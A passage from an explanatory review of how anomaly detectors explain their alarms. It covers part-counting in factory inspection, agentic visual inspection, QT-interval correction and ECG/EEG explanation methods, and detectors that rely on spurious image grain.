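The 1,000 pixels can lie anywhere in the compartment. A scratch has a definite outline, so sₖ can equal the full area of the region, and the formula then gives the ordinary PRO. A map that marked every pixel would otherwise get a perfect score, so researchers limit how many normal pixels a map may mark. *SAM-LAD* sets the limit at 5%.

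The allowance can be so large that location no longer matters. According to *SPACE* (2024), when a splicing connector is missing, the annotated region is the entire image. No marked pixel can then be in the wrong place, so a map that marked only an empty corner would get a full score if the corner were large enough. *SPACE* reports the opposite problem with its own maps, which are so fine that they usually cover less than the required area. Fučka and colleagues note that most comparable papers leave out localisation results because the annotated regions for logical anomalies are ambiguous, and put their own in a supplement. A good sPRO on such images is therefore weak evidence that an inspector looking at the map would realise what is missing.

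### Counting the parts

A message that the bag should hold two washers but holds one would avoid the problem of location. The detector in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) produces such messages. It combines five scores from models that other researchers trained. Two come from PatchCore memory banks, two compare how often visual patterns occur in the image, regardless of where, and the fifth comes from counting.

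For the count, a person supplies a short list of names, such as "screw", "nut" and "washer". A segmentation model called SAM3 outlines every object that seems to match a name and attaches a confidence to each. Because the number of objects depends on how much confidence the system demands, Li and colleagues count at five different levels and keep all five numbers. They then compare each count cⱼ with its mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ on normal images they had held back, and add up the differences:

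s = Σⱼ wⱼ |cⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ

The weight wⱼ reduces the influence of counts that fluctuate even when nothing is wrong:

vⱼ = σⱼ / (|μⱼ| + 0.3)  and  wⱼ = 1 / (1 + (vⱼ / 0.25)²)

The system keeps σⱼ at 0.3 or above to avoid dividing by zero when a count never varies. Suppose a good bag holds two washers and two nuts. SAM3 always counts the washers correctly, but the nuts touch one another and its count of them varies from bag to bag.

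| | Washers | Nuts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean count on good bags | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation used | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Weight | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Added to s when one is missing, at each confidence level | 2.62 | 0.43 |
| Added over all five levels | 13.1 | 2.1 |

One missing washer thus adds about six times as much to the score as one missing nut, although the customer may need both equally.

The five scores have different scales, so the system divides each by the value that 99% of held-back normal images stay below. A result above 1 is then unusual for a normal image. If that value is 6.5 for the count, and all other counts are at their means, the bag without a washer gets 13.1/6.5 ≈ 2.0 and the bag without a nut only 0.33. The system combines the five rescaled scores ŝ by raising each to the sixth power, adding them up and taking the sixth root:

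S = (Σ ŝ⁶)^(1/6)

The sixth power lets one high score dominate. If the count score is 2.0 and the other four scores are all 0.8, S is about 2.0. If all five are 0.8, S is about 1.05. Simple addition would give 5.2 and 4.0, a much smaller relative difference.

On MVTec LOCO, the detector reaches an average AUROC of 0.890 for logical anomalies and 0.959 for structural ones, compared with 0.797 and 0.877 for PatchCore. Without the count, the logical score falls to 0.856. The logical score also varies a lot between products, from 0.994 for breakfast boxes to 0.772 for bags of screws. Li and colleagues show two normal bags with identical contents for which SAM3 returned different numbers of nuts. PSAD, an earlier method that learns from hand-labelled parts, reaches 0.993 on the bags of screws, so the faults are visible in the photographs and the detector's weakness is its counting.

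### What agreement on the type of anomaly shows

The system uses the same rescaled scores to explain the anomaly. For structural evidence, it adds up the amounts by which the two PatchCore scores exceed 1, and for logical evidence it does the same with the other three scores. It then labels the anomaly structural or logical according to which total is larger. It shows a heatmap for a structural anomaly. For a logical one, it reports the count that contributed most, giving the observed value and then the normal one, such as "label: 0 vs. 2" for a juice bottle.

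Li and colleagues compared the system's choice between "structural" and "logical" with the benchmark's labels. The two agreed for 73.8% of anomalies, averaged over the five products. Based on the number of test images of each kind, always answering "logical" would be right 55.9% of the time on the same average. The system does clearly better than that overall, but not on pushpins, where its agreement is 52.9%. Always answering "logical" would do equally well there, since 91 of the 172 anomalies are logical.

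The 73.8% measures how often the chosen type is correct, though Li and colleagues take it as a sign that the explanations reflect the evidence behind the detector's decisions. If the detector miscounts nuts and the explanation gives that count, the explanation is faithful but wrong. The better argument for faithfulness is that the explanation reuses the scores that produced the alarm. But two of the three "logical" scores involve no counting, so one of them could set off the alarm while the inspector reads a message about a count that had little to do with it.

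The agreement figure also doesn't measure whether the message is correct. The system can correctly call an anomaly logical and then name the wrong part, or the right part with the wrong number. An inspector can catch such mistakes by counting the parts in the bag, which takes a few seconds and needs no knowledge of the detector. The message is therefore easier to check than a coloured patch, and it also identifies what differs and from which normal. But the "normal" count is an average over photographs of good bags, so the inspector needs the parts list to confirm that a bag with three washers instead of two is unacceptable.

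### When one photograph isn't enough

Further analysis of the photographs would not reliably show how deep the scratches on the two brackets are. Someone has to collect more evidence, and researchers are now trying to have the inspection system decide when this is necessary. The review that ScienceNet summarises, published in *Engineering Intelligent Manufacturing*, covers agentic manufacturing visual inspection, in which a model chooses the next inspection step for each product instead of running the same steps every time. The review comes from a group led by Zhang Hui and Wang Yaonan at Hunan University, with partners in China, the United States and Singapore.

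According to the notice, such a system states what it has to establish about the product, records the observations and reference material it already has, and identifies the open questions. If the evidence is insufficient, it can take pictures from another angle or under different light, look up suitable normal examples and process documents, measure the product's geometry, or ask a person to review the case. It then adds the new information to what it had and reassesses whether it can reach a conclusion.

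For a scratched bracket, the system must determine whether the mark is a scratch deeper than 0.05 mm. It might first light the bracket from the other side, because a reflection would move or vanish. If the mark stays in place, the system would then measure its depth with a gauge. Under the rule given earlier, a reading of 0.03 mm or 0.07 mm is conclusive, but a reading of 0.045 mm is not, and the system should then request a more precise measurement or call an inspector. Because the tolerance and measurement error are known, the system can tell exactly when the evidence is insufficient. No such rule exists for a requirement such as "no unsightly marks", so the system would have to rely on the model's own confidence estimate.

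Existing systems carry out parts of this process. *Inspect Before You Decide* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model receives a photograph of the part and one of a normal part, makes a first judgement, and then lists components or regions to examine more closely. A second model finds them in the image. The system does this whether or not the first judgement was sound, so it does not have to detect when that judgement is uncertain.

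*IndusAgent* (2026) gives more choice to the model, which may use any of six tools or none before it answers. Five of them crop, enhance, measure, compare or analyse the existing photograph, and the sixth gets a description from a larger model. None can show the part from another side or under different lighting. The procedure always ends after two rounds, even if the question is still unresolved.

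*ADClaw* (2026) can choose further views of a part. In one test, aiming six views at suspected anomalies showed the defects better than choosing six views to cover as much of the surface as possible, and still covered most of the surface. Another test compared *ADClaw* with a system that had the same model, tools and normal examples but called tools freely, without organising the evidence around open questions. *ADClaw* did better by 2.58 percentage points on tasks about anomalies and 2.06 on tasks about defects. It also raised the image-level AUROC by about 0.03 with fewer calls to its visual tools. The gains are modest, but since both systems had the same tools, they probably come from keeping track of what is still unknown. These results measure accuracy, and a plant would also need to know how often the system settles a case that it should have passed to a person.

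A system also needs access to the right rules, many of which exist only in standards documents and in the heads of experienced staff. In November 2026, Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* described a project to inspect welds at a Pennsylvania manufacturer, where a person currently checks them by eye. Students are training models to find cracks, pores and undercut (a groove melted into the metal beside the weld), and are linking welding rules and standards in a graph that engineers can extend. The planned system would identify the defect, trace its likely cause and suggest a new machine setting, which a welder would check before changing anything.

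## What would explain an abnormal heartbeat or brain recording?

A factory's specification defines which deviations matter. Doctors have similar rules for reading heart and brain recordings, but many of these concern the time between two waves, the regularity of a rhythm or a missing wave. A map can show a scratch by colouring it, but it is less obvious what the map should colour when two ordinary waves are too far apart.

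### How doctors read a heartbeat

A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) lasts ten seconds. Electrodes on the skin supply twelve leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. According to Fernando and colleagues, the electricity starts at the top of the heart and travels to the bottom. Doctors use the time intervals to find irregular activity and the strength of the signal to find regions of the heart under strain.

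A normal heartbeat produces three features in the recording. The P wave is a small bump that appears when the upper chambers activate. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike that appears when the lower chambers activate and pump the blood out. The T wave is a broader bump that appears as the lower chambers recover. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. The RR interval is the time between the peaks of consecutive QRS complexes, so an RR interval of 1.0 second means 60 beats a minute.

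Sometimes one wave has a strange shape, and a map that marks it is useful. In many conditions, though, each wave looks ordinary on its own.

| Condition | What is abnormal | The individual waves |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus bradycardia | The heart beats too slowly | Normal |
| First-degree heart block | The PR interval is longer than 200 ms | Normal |
| Second-degree heart block | Some P waves have no QRS complex after them | Often normal, where present |
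| Atrial fibrillation | There are no P waves and the beats come irregularly | QRS complexes often normal |
| Dextrocardia (heart on the right side of the chest) | The leads show the wrong pattern relative to one another | Normal shapes, but in the wrong leads |

In second-degree heart block, a map can at best colour the flat line where the missing spike should have been, as with the empty compartment in the box of pushpins. In sinus bradycardia, all the gaps between beats are too long, so there is no reason to mark one more strongly than another. The same heart rate can also be normal in one context and a health concern in another, as Fernando and colleagues point out. For example, 45 beats a minute may be normal for a sleeping athlete but not for someone who has just fainted.

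### One QT interval, two meanings

The QT interval shows how context can change the meaning of a single stretch of an ECG. *Dilemma of Finding the Most Useful QTc Formula* notes that several population studies have linked a long QT interval to sudden cardiac death. But the interval also shortens when the heart beats faster, so doctors adjust it to the value they would expect at 60 beats a minute. The most common adjustment is Bazett's formula,

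QTc = QT / √RR

with RR in seconds. Suppose a patient's QT interval is 400 ms. If the beats are 1.0 s apart, the corrected value is 400/√1.0 = 400 ms, which is normal. If they are 0.64 s apart, it is 400/0.8 = 500 ms. Doctors usually consider a corrected value above about 450 ms in men or 460 ms in women too long, and 500 ms a sign of serious risk. The stretch from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave can look the same in both recordings, so a map that highlights it can't show why one is normal and the other worrying. The reason lies partly outside the stretch, in the distance to the neighbouring beat.

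Bazett's formula is inaccurate at fast and slow heart rates. *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment* gives two alternatives. Fridericia's formula divides the QT interval by the cube root of RR instead of the square root, and the Framingham formula adds 154 × (1 − RR) milliseconds to the QT interval.

| QT | RR | Beats a minute | Bazett | Fridericia | Framingham |
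|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 1.00 s | 60 | 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| 400 ms | 0.64 s | 94 | 500 ms | 464 ms | 455 ms |
| 480 ms | 1.44 s | 42 | 400 ms | 425 ms | 412 ms |

The longest QT interval in the table, 480 ms, is normal by all three formulas. At 94 beats a minute, the patient is slightly over the limit by one formula and at serious risk by another.

After a good correction, the QT value should no longer rise or fall with RR. *Which QT Correction Formulae to Use for QT Monitoring?* fitted a line to the corrected values and found a slope of 0.004 for Fridericia and −0.005 for Framingham, but −0.071 for Bazett. When the beats come 100 ms closer together, Bazett's value therefore rises by about 7 ms on average. Among the 1,190 patients whose hearts beat at least 80 times a minute, Bazett's value averaged 438 ms, compared with 414 ms for Fridericia. Part of the 500 ms in the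 example is therefore probably due to over-correction. No formula is right for everyone, because the relation between QT and heart rate differs from person to person.

A useful explanation of this alarm would give the numbers that a coloured stretch of the recording leaves out: the QT interval, the RR interval, the corrected QT value and the limit for this patient. It would also give the correction formula, so that a doctor could check the two intervals on the recording and redo the calculation.

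### What an ECG detector marks

Current ECG detectors mostly rebuild the recording and colour the places where the copy is poor. Garreta Basora and Mulayim (2025), in *An Attention-Augmented VAE-BiLSTM Framework for Anomaly Detection in 12-Lead ECG Signals*, developed three autoencoders using about 100,000 normal recordings. On a separate Chinese dataset, the autoencoders reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80. For the simplest of the three, the map of a normal ECG is darkest at every QRS complex. This spike is so tall and steep that a copy that is slightly too low or late produces a large error. The overall score stayed below the threshold, so the detector raised no alarm, but anyone who opened the map would see dark marks on every beat.

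Their system can also lose an anomaly before the detector receives the signal, because it first filters out electrical noise and slow baseline drift. In one abnormal recording, the filtering weakened small shifts in the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Such shifts can be signs of disease. Garreta Basora and Mulayim built a dashboard to display the maps, but no medical professionals helped design or evaluate the system, a limitation they acknowledge.

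A larger system partly corrects for the tall spikes. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic-Aware Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection Pretraining for Equitable Rare Cardiac Diagnosis*, used 1,089,367 ECGs from 2012 to 2021, covering 116 types of heart condition and signal feature. They hide parts of each recording and train a network to fill them in, using both the whole ten seconds and one heartbeat at a time. The network also estimates how uncertain it is about each reading. For the whole recording, the map at each reading is

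S = (x − x̂)² / σ + (x − x̂ₜ)²

where x is the true reading, x̂ the restored one and σ the uncertainty. The second restored value, x̂ₜ, comes from a part of the network that also receives a smoothed version of the signal showing its trend. The system adds a similar first term for each heartbeat, and the anomaly score is the average over all readings.

Dividing by σ lowers the score where the network predicts a larger error, so a small deviation in a flat part of the beat can stand out as much as a large one at the spike. For example, if the copy is off by 0.2 at a spike where σ is 0.04, the first term is 0.2²/0.04 = 1. An error of 0.05 in a flat stretch where σ is 0.0025 gives the same value, since 0.05²/0.0025 = 1.

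Huang and colleagues tested the detector on 189,440 recordings from 2021, about half of them abnormal, and it reached an AUROC of 0.912. To test how well the map located abnormalities, two cardiologists marked the abnormal readings in 500 ECGs. The map's AUROC against their marks was 0.765, compared with 0.649 for the best rival method. The map is thus much less reliable than the detector's classification of whole ECGs as normal or abnormal.

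Like the maps of the scuffed and stained brackets, even a perfectly placed map would show where a heartbeat is abnormal but not how. Suppose the detector's copy has a narrow T wave that peaks 300 ms after the spike, but the patient's peaks at 400 ms, and both waves have a height of 0.3. At each of these times, one trace has a wave and the other is flat, so the squared error is 0.09. The map shows two equal spots, including one at 300 ms, where the recording is flat. The map would be the same if the copy's wave peaked at 400 ms and the patient's at 300 ms, so a user could not tell a late T wave from an early one.

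Attribution doesn't remove this difficulty. *Explainable Transformer-Based Approach for ECG Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Heuchenne and colleagues, 2026) uses SHAP, a game-theory method, to find which time windows contributed most to a detector's reconstruction error. In the T wave example, this would identify the windows around 300 and 400 ms but wouldn't show that the wave came late.

### What doctors make of the marked stretches

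Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, asked two physicians to interpret heatmaps from a classifier that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG. The physicians expected the map to highlight the same part of every heartbeat. It usually didn't, and neither could link the coloured areas to a consistent feature of the waves. Their confidence in the model fell after they saw the maps. The task was unusually hard to explain because doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so the physicians had no known sign to look for. The classifier was also right only 74% of the time.

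The choice of heatmap method can also matter. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared twelve attribution methods on classifiers for nine ECG findings. Methods that work on different principles produced very different maps. When the researchers retrained a classifier from different random starting values, the same method often highlighted different stretches of the ECG, even though every classifier performed well. They suggest counterfactual explanations or models interpretable by design as possible alternatives.

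Huang and colleagues gave doctors a list of likely findings instead of a map. After training the detector, they added a classifier trained on labelled ECGs, which listed the five most likely findings for each recording. Six cardiologists at a Shanghai hospital took part in a test on 238 ECGs. Without a time limit, they identified the key diseases in 77.3% of cases unaided and 84.0% with the list. For rare conditions, the share they caught rose from 46.9% to 71.4%. The classifier alone was right in 81.9% of cases.

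These results support giving cardiologists a short list of named conditions, but they are not evidence for the map, because the help did not include it. A list of names doesn't show why the classifier favours one condition, so a cardiologist has to look for the signs in the recording.

### Explaining a brain recording with a similar one

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through small metal discs on the scalp. Doctors use it to study sleep and epilepsy and, in intensive care, to watch for seizures and other patterns that may harm the brain. Each channel of the recording shows the activity at a different place on the head.

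Four of the harmful patterns differ in how the activity is spread across channels and time. Doctors call a pattern lateralised if it is mainly on one side of the head and generalised if it is on both. Periodic discharges are waves with gaps between them, whereas rhythmic delta activity is a slow wave that repeats without gaps. A map that marked one discharge would not show whether the other side of the head had the same activity or how long the gap was before the next discharge.

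In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024), Barnett, Guo and colleagues tried to explain such patterns by showing a similar recording. Rudin, the critic of saliency maps, is one of the study's two senior authors. The model is a classifier trained on labelled EEGs to distinguish seizures, the four patterns above and "other", which includes normal recordings. The researchers had 50,697 EEG samples from 2,711 intensive-care patients, labelled by 124 raters. Two raters agreed on a label only 52% of the time on average, so the researchers treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

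The model compares each new EEG with 45 prototypes, which are real recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. Thirty of them represent a single category, and 15 represent a mixture of two. The model turns the new EEG into a list of 1,275 numbers, z, and computes its similarity to the list p of each prototype:

s = 64 × (z · p) / (‖z‖ ‖p‖)

The similarity is 64 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each prototype then raises the score of its own category and lowers the others. Suppose there were only two prototypes, each with a starting weight of +1 for its own category and −1 for the other. If the new EEG had a similarity of 48 to the lateralised prototype and 16 to the generalised one, the lateralised category would score 48 − 16 = 32 and the generalised category 16 − 48 = −32. Training adjusts the weights, and a final step turns the scores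 into probabilities. The explanation is faithful in that the similarities it shows are the ones used to compute the answer.

Eight people completed the user study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from fields such as neurology and dermatology, and none was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 EEGs twice, two weeks apart, once without help and once with one similar prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities. Mean accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight did better with help. They also took longer with help, 32 seconds per EEG instead of 25.

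Practice probably explains a little of the gain. The five participants who had help in the second round improved by 27 percentage points on average, and the three who had it in the first round were 20 points better with help than without. Practice would have reduced the difference for those three, so most of the effect seems to come from the help. With groups this small, the difference between 27 and 20 could also be due to chance.

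It is much less clear that the prototypes caused the improvement. Participants also saw a bar chart of the probabilities, so they could have improved by choosing the category with the tallest bar. Barnett and colleagues did not include a round with the bar chart alone, which would have separated its effect from that of the prototypes. One participant praised the probabilities, and another said the system struggled most with finding a comparable EEG. The researchers had also chosen EEGs on which the experts largely agreed, so the study doesn't show how much the system helps in ambiguous cases.

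The prototype also does not explain why the model rates two recordings as similar. The reason could be the height of the waves, the gaps between them or their position on the head, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that doctors must infer this themselves. A detector trained only on normal EEGs would have no labelled examples of disease to show. It could retrieve the most similar normal recording, but the hospital would have to add a collection of diagnosed cases before the detector could show a similar seizure.

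*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) continues this approach with ProtoEEG-kNN, which uses similar EEGs to explain its detection of epileptiform discharges, brief abnormal waves that occur between seizures in people with epilepsy. Other classifiers have come close to experts in accuracy. *Rewiring the brain*, a 2026 review, describes SCORE-AI, which was developed on 30,493 routine EEGs. In a test with recordings from several centres, it correctly classified 90% of the EEGs without the abnormality, compared with 73.3% for the consensus of three experts. It detected 86.7% of the abnormal EEGs, compared with 93.3% for the experts. A doctor who disagrees with such a system could therefore be right or wrong, and needs a way to tell.

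### What cardiologists said about altered ECGs

A prototype comes from another patient, who may differ in many ways unrelated to the disease. A counterfactual explanation starts from the patient's own recording and changes it until the model would classify it as normal. For the QT interval of 400 ms with beats 0.64 s apart, there are at least two such changes. Bazett's value falls to 400 ms if the QT interval is shortened to 320 ms, or if the QT interval stays the same and the beats are spaced 1.0 s apart. The first change suggests that the heart recovers too slowly, and the second that it beats too fast.

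For a bachelor's thesis, *Generating Counterfactual Explanations for Electrocardiography Classification with Native Guide*, Andres (2021) asked two experienced cardiologists from one German clinic about altered ECGs. A program altered each ECG by replacing part of it with the matching part of a similar recording until a classifier's output changed. The interviews used six recordings, and each cardiologist saw four.

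Neither doctor had seen such explanations before, and both were interested. They thought the altered recordings looked like real ECGs and suggested using them to train junior doctors. The head doctor wanted much smaller changes, just enough to reach the border between normal and abnormal, and saw little use in some examples because the classifier had misclassified the original ECG. The senior doctor found all the examples plausible and useful. Two opinions from one workplace can't show how views vary with experience, and Andres did not measure whether the altered ECGs led to better diagnoses.

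The senior doctor especially liked seeing the original and altered recordings laid over each other. When the first spikes were aligned, later beats drifted apart and showed a delay that colouring part of the recording would not have revealed. However, to align the recordings, Andres stretched or squeezed the borrowed one to match the patient's heart rate, which also changed its intervals. For example, if a normal recording with beats 1.0 s apart and a QT interval of 400 ms is squeezed to 0.64 s between beats, its QT interval becomes 256 ms. Bazett's formula corrects that to 320 ms, which is abnormally short. A doctor who took the squeezed recording as the normal example would then overestimate how far the patient's QT interval exceeded normal.

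## Can a detector mark the right place for the wrong reason?

The squeezed heartbeat in Andres's study could look like a real, normal ECG and still give the doctor a misleading comparison. A heatmap can also look right and mislead, because it may cover a crack exactly while the score depends partly on something else, such as grain in the photograph. Since the alarm and the location are both correct, nobody has a reason to doubt the detector until the photographs change.

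### Three ways to judge a map

| Property | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The map convinces a person | Ask inspectors or doctors |
| Localisation accuracy | The map overlaps the defect | Compare it with the area that annotators marked |
| Faithfulness | The map shows what drove the model's output | Change the input and see whether the output responds as the map implies |

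*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing models, warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Localisation accuracy does not measure faithfulness, because annotators mark where the defect is without knowing what the model used. A faithful map of a bad detector should look wrong. If it highlights the conveyor belt, for example, the engineer learns that the detector is relying on the belt.

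*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that don't agree with one another. One test removes the inputs with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls. Another checks that the attributions add up to the output. Some methods pass this second test trivially. For example, an autoencoder's squared-error map passes because the score is the sum of the map.

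### A detector that depended on image grain

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that marked real defects but depended on the wrong evidence. Clever Hans was a horse that people believed could do arithmetic, but it was responding to its trainer's unintended gestures.

The detector, D2Neighbors, is very simple. It compares a photograph x, pixel by pixel, with every training image u of a good part. The score is a soft minimum of the squared distances ‖x − u‖², so the nearest training images largely determine it. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score,

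F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

which is 1 for a perfect detector. They kept the five MVTec AD products on which D2Neighbors reached about 0.9 or more: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

To explain a score, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from the output:

1. Divide the score among the training images, giving most of it to the nearest ones. Call the share of training image j Rⱼ.
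2. Divide each Rⱼ among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences. Pixel i receives Σⱼ Rⱼ (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)² / ‖x − uⱼ‖².
3. For a second explanation, describe each difference x − uⱼ as a sum of wave patterns vₖ, from broad gradients (low frequencies) to fine grain (high frequencies). Pattern k receives Σⱼ Rⱼ (vₖ · (x − uⱼ))² / ‖x − uⱼ‖².

The last step divides the same score differently without changing the detector. For example, suppose a stain makes two neighbouring pixels each differ from normal by 3, whereas grain makes one differ by 3 and the other by −3. If d₁ and d₂ are the two differences, the broad pattern measures (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and the fine pattern measures (d₁ − d₂)/√2.

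| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Broad pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain (3, 3) | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Grain (3, −3) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

The pixel maps are identical, but the frequencies separate the stain from the grain.

On the real photographs, the pixel maps gave most of their weight to the actual defects and some to the background. In the frequency analysis, the background weight came mostly from fine detail, such as the individual bristles of a toothbrush, the stripes in wood and specks on a pill. The defects showed up mainly in the middle frequencies.

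Kauffmann and colleagues then tested whether the fine detail mattered. D2Neighbors works on photographs reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. The original resizing program kept one pixel from each neighbourhood and dropped the rest, which left the images grainy. The researchers trained the detector on these images, then tested it on images resized with a better program that smooths neighbouring pixels together (antialiasing). A factory might make the same change in a routine software update. The average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective items the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

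This happens because the grain had been adding to every score. Suppose the threshold is 10, a defect contributes 6 and the grain contributes 5. The defective part scores 11 and the detector flags it. If smoother images reduce the grain's contribution to 2, the same part scores 8 and passes, although the defect is as visible as before.

To fix this, the researchers blurred every image before both training and inspection. The table gives F1 scores for each product, including those for PatchCore, which they tested in the same way.

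| Detector and test images | Bottle | Capsule | Pill | Toothbrush | Wood | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors, grainy | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, smooth | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur, smooth | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, grainy | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| PatchCore, smooth | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
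| PatchCore with blur, smooth | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

"Wrong reason" is slightly too strong for this case, because the defects did contribute to the scores. Part of the loss may also come from the threshold. In the example, a good part would score 5 before the change and 2 after it, so a threshold of 6 would still separate it from the defective part at 8. F1 scores at one threshold don't show how much of the loss a new threshold would recover. But a plant that didn't know about the grain would have no reason to reset the threshold after an update that improved its images.

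PatchCore's result matters more in practice, since factories are more likely to use something like it. Its map is close to faithful, but it doesn't show that the distances depend on how the photograph was resized. The frequency analysis covered only D2Neighbors, so the cause of PatchCore's drop is less certain. For toothbrushes, Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that smoothing weakens thin, bent bristles until the borrowed network no longer detects them. But their blur also weakens the bristles, yet PatchCore does better with the blur than it did originally. A mismatch between grainy training images and smooth test images seems at least as likely a cause.

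Blurring won't suit every product. It would also weaken a hairline scratch, and a crude comparison of pixels already worked well on these five products.

### Earlier evidence from three kinds of detector

Some of the same researchers had studied the problem four years earlier. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) compared three detectors on all 15 MVTec AD products and on altered handwritten digits. The detectors were kernel density estimation, which is closely related to D2Neighbors; an autoencoder; and a deep one-class model, which turns the image into a feature vector and measures the vector's distance from a fixed centre.

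For each detector and product, they calculated

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

The study measures detection accuracy as the AUROC and explanation accuracy as the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the annotated defect. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The study multiplies both measures by 100. For each detector, the table shows the manufactured product with the highest Clever Hans score. Subtracting that score from the AUROC gives the explanation accuracy.

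| Detector | Product | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimation | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class model | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |

All three detectors separate good items from defective ones very well on these products, but their maps match the defects poorly. One photograph, taken from above, shows a bottle with a large contamination in the centre, but the autoencoder's score came from fine details near the rim.

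The researchers trace these failures to how the detectors work. When images have very many pixels, all the training images are almost equally far from the photograph being tested, so kernel density estimation in effect compares it with the average good item. Every piece of wood has stripes that differ from the average, and those differences outweigh a few small holes. The autoencoder may reproduce a large, plain contamination more easily than the intricate rim of a normal bottle. The deep model's network discards some kinds of detail before it measures any distance. More training images would not fix these weaknesses. Averaging the three detectors' scores reduced the Clever Hans effect, though the deep model alone still had a higher AUROC.

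The measure is rough. A detector that guessed at random would have an AUROC of 50, and if its maps missed every defect, it would get a Clever Hans score of 50 even though its detection results would not have misled anyone. The measure also penalises incomplete maps. If a defect covers 100 pixels and the map marks 25 of them equally and nothing else, the cosine similarity is 25/(√25 × √100) = 0.5, even though every marked pixel is correct. More importantly, the measure treats overlap with the defect as the right reason, so it can flag an autoencoder that responds to the rim of a bottle but not a detector that responds to grain within the defect.

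On FLAIR brain scans, a type of MRI, tumours usually appear bright. *MedIAnomaly* (2024) found that marking the bright pixels gave the second-best tumour outlines of the methods it compared, ahead of some advanced ones. A map that covers a tumour is therefore weak evidence that the detector has learned what healthy anatomy looks like. The detector may be responding to brightness, in which case it would miss a lesion as bright as the surrounding tissue.

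A correct result for a whole image is even weaker evidence. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, tested four newer detectors on scans of 312 people with brain tumours. When the axes of one detector's stored maps were in the wrong order, its AUROC for marking the right points fell from 0.873 to 0.583, but its AUROC for picking out abnormal slices barely changed. A researcher who checked only the slices would not have noticed that the maps pointed to the wrong places.

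### LIME, SHAP and the screws

The methods so far use the detector's internal formulas. LIME and SHAP need only its output, so researchers can apply them to almost any model. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into regions and makes many copies, each with a random selection of regions replaced. It records the model's output for each copy, then fits a simple formula that adds up one number per region, which is that region's attribution. SHAP, the game-theory method that Nguyen and colleagues used on ECGs, measures how much the output changes when a region is added to those already present, and averages this change over the possible orders of adding the regions.

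Suppose a detector's score is the largest error in an image with two regions, A and B, and replacing a region removes its error.

| Regions left as photographed | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Region A raises the score by 0.5 if it is added first and by 0.2 if it is added after B, so SHAP gives it the average, 0.35. Region B raises the score by 0.3 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added after A, so it gets 0.15. The two values add up to the full score of 0.5. LIME gives the same two values here if it weights the four copies equally. With more regions and unequal weights, the two methods can give different results.

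Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, applied both methods to MVTec AD photographs of hazelnuts and screws. Their detector was a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder trained partly to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The anomaly score was the largest difference at any pixel between the photograph and its rebuilt version. The detector classified 90% of the hazelnuts and 80% of the screws correctly, with thresholds chosen on the test images themselves. The result for screws is only slightly better than the 74% that flagging every screw would have achieved, since 119 of the 160 were defective.

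The researchers then compared the LIME and SHAP maps with the annotated defects. They show four correctly flagged screws where the highest attributions lay in areas without any defect. On one of them, both methods gave low values to the damaged thread. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the detector may have flagged this screw for the wrong reason. In the opposite case, the detector passed a cracked hazelnut although both maps marked the crack.

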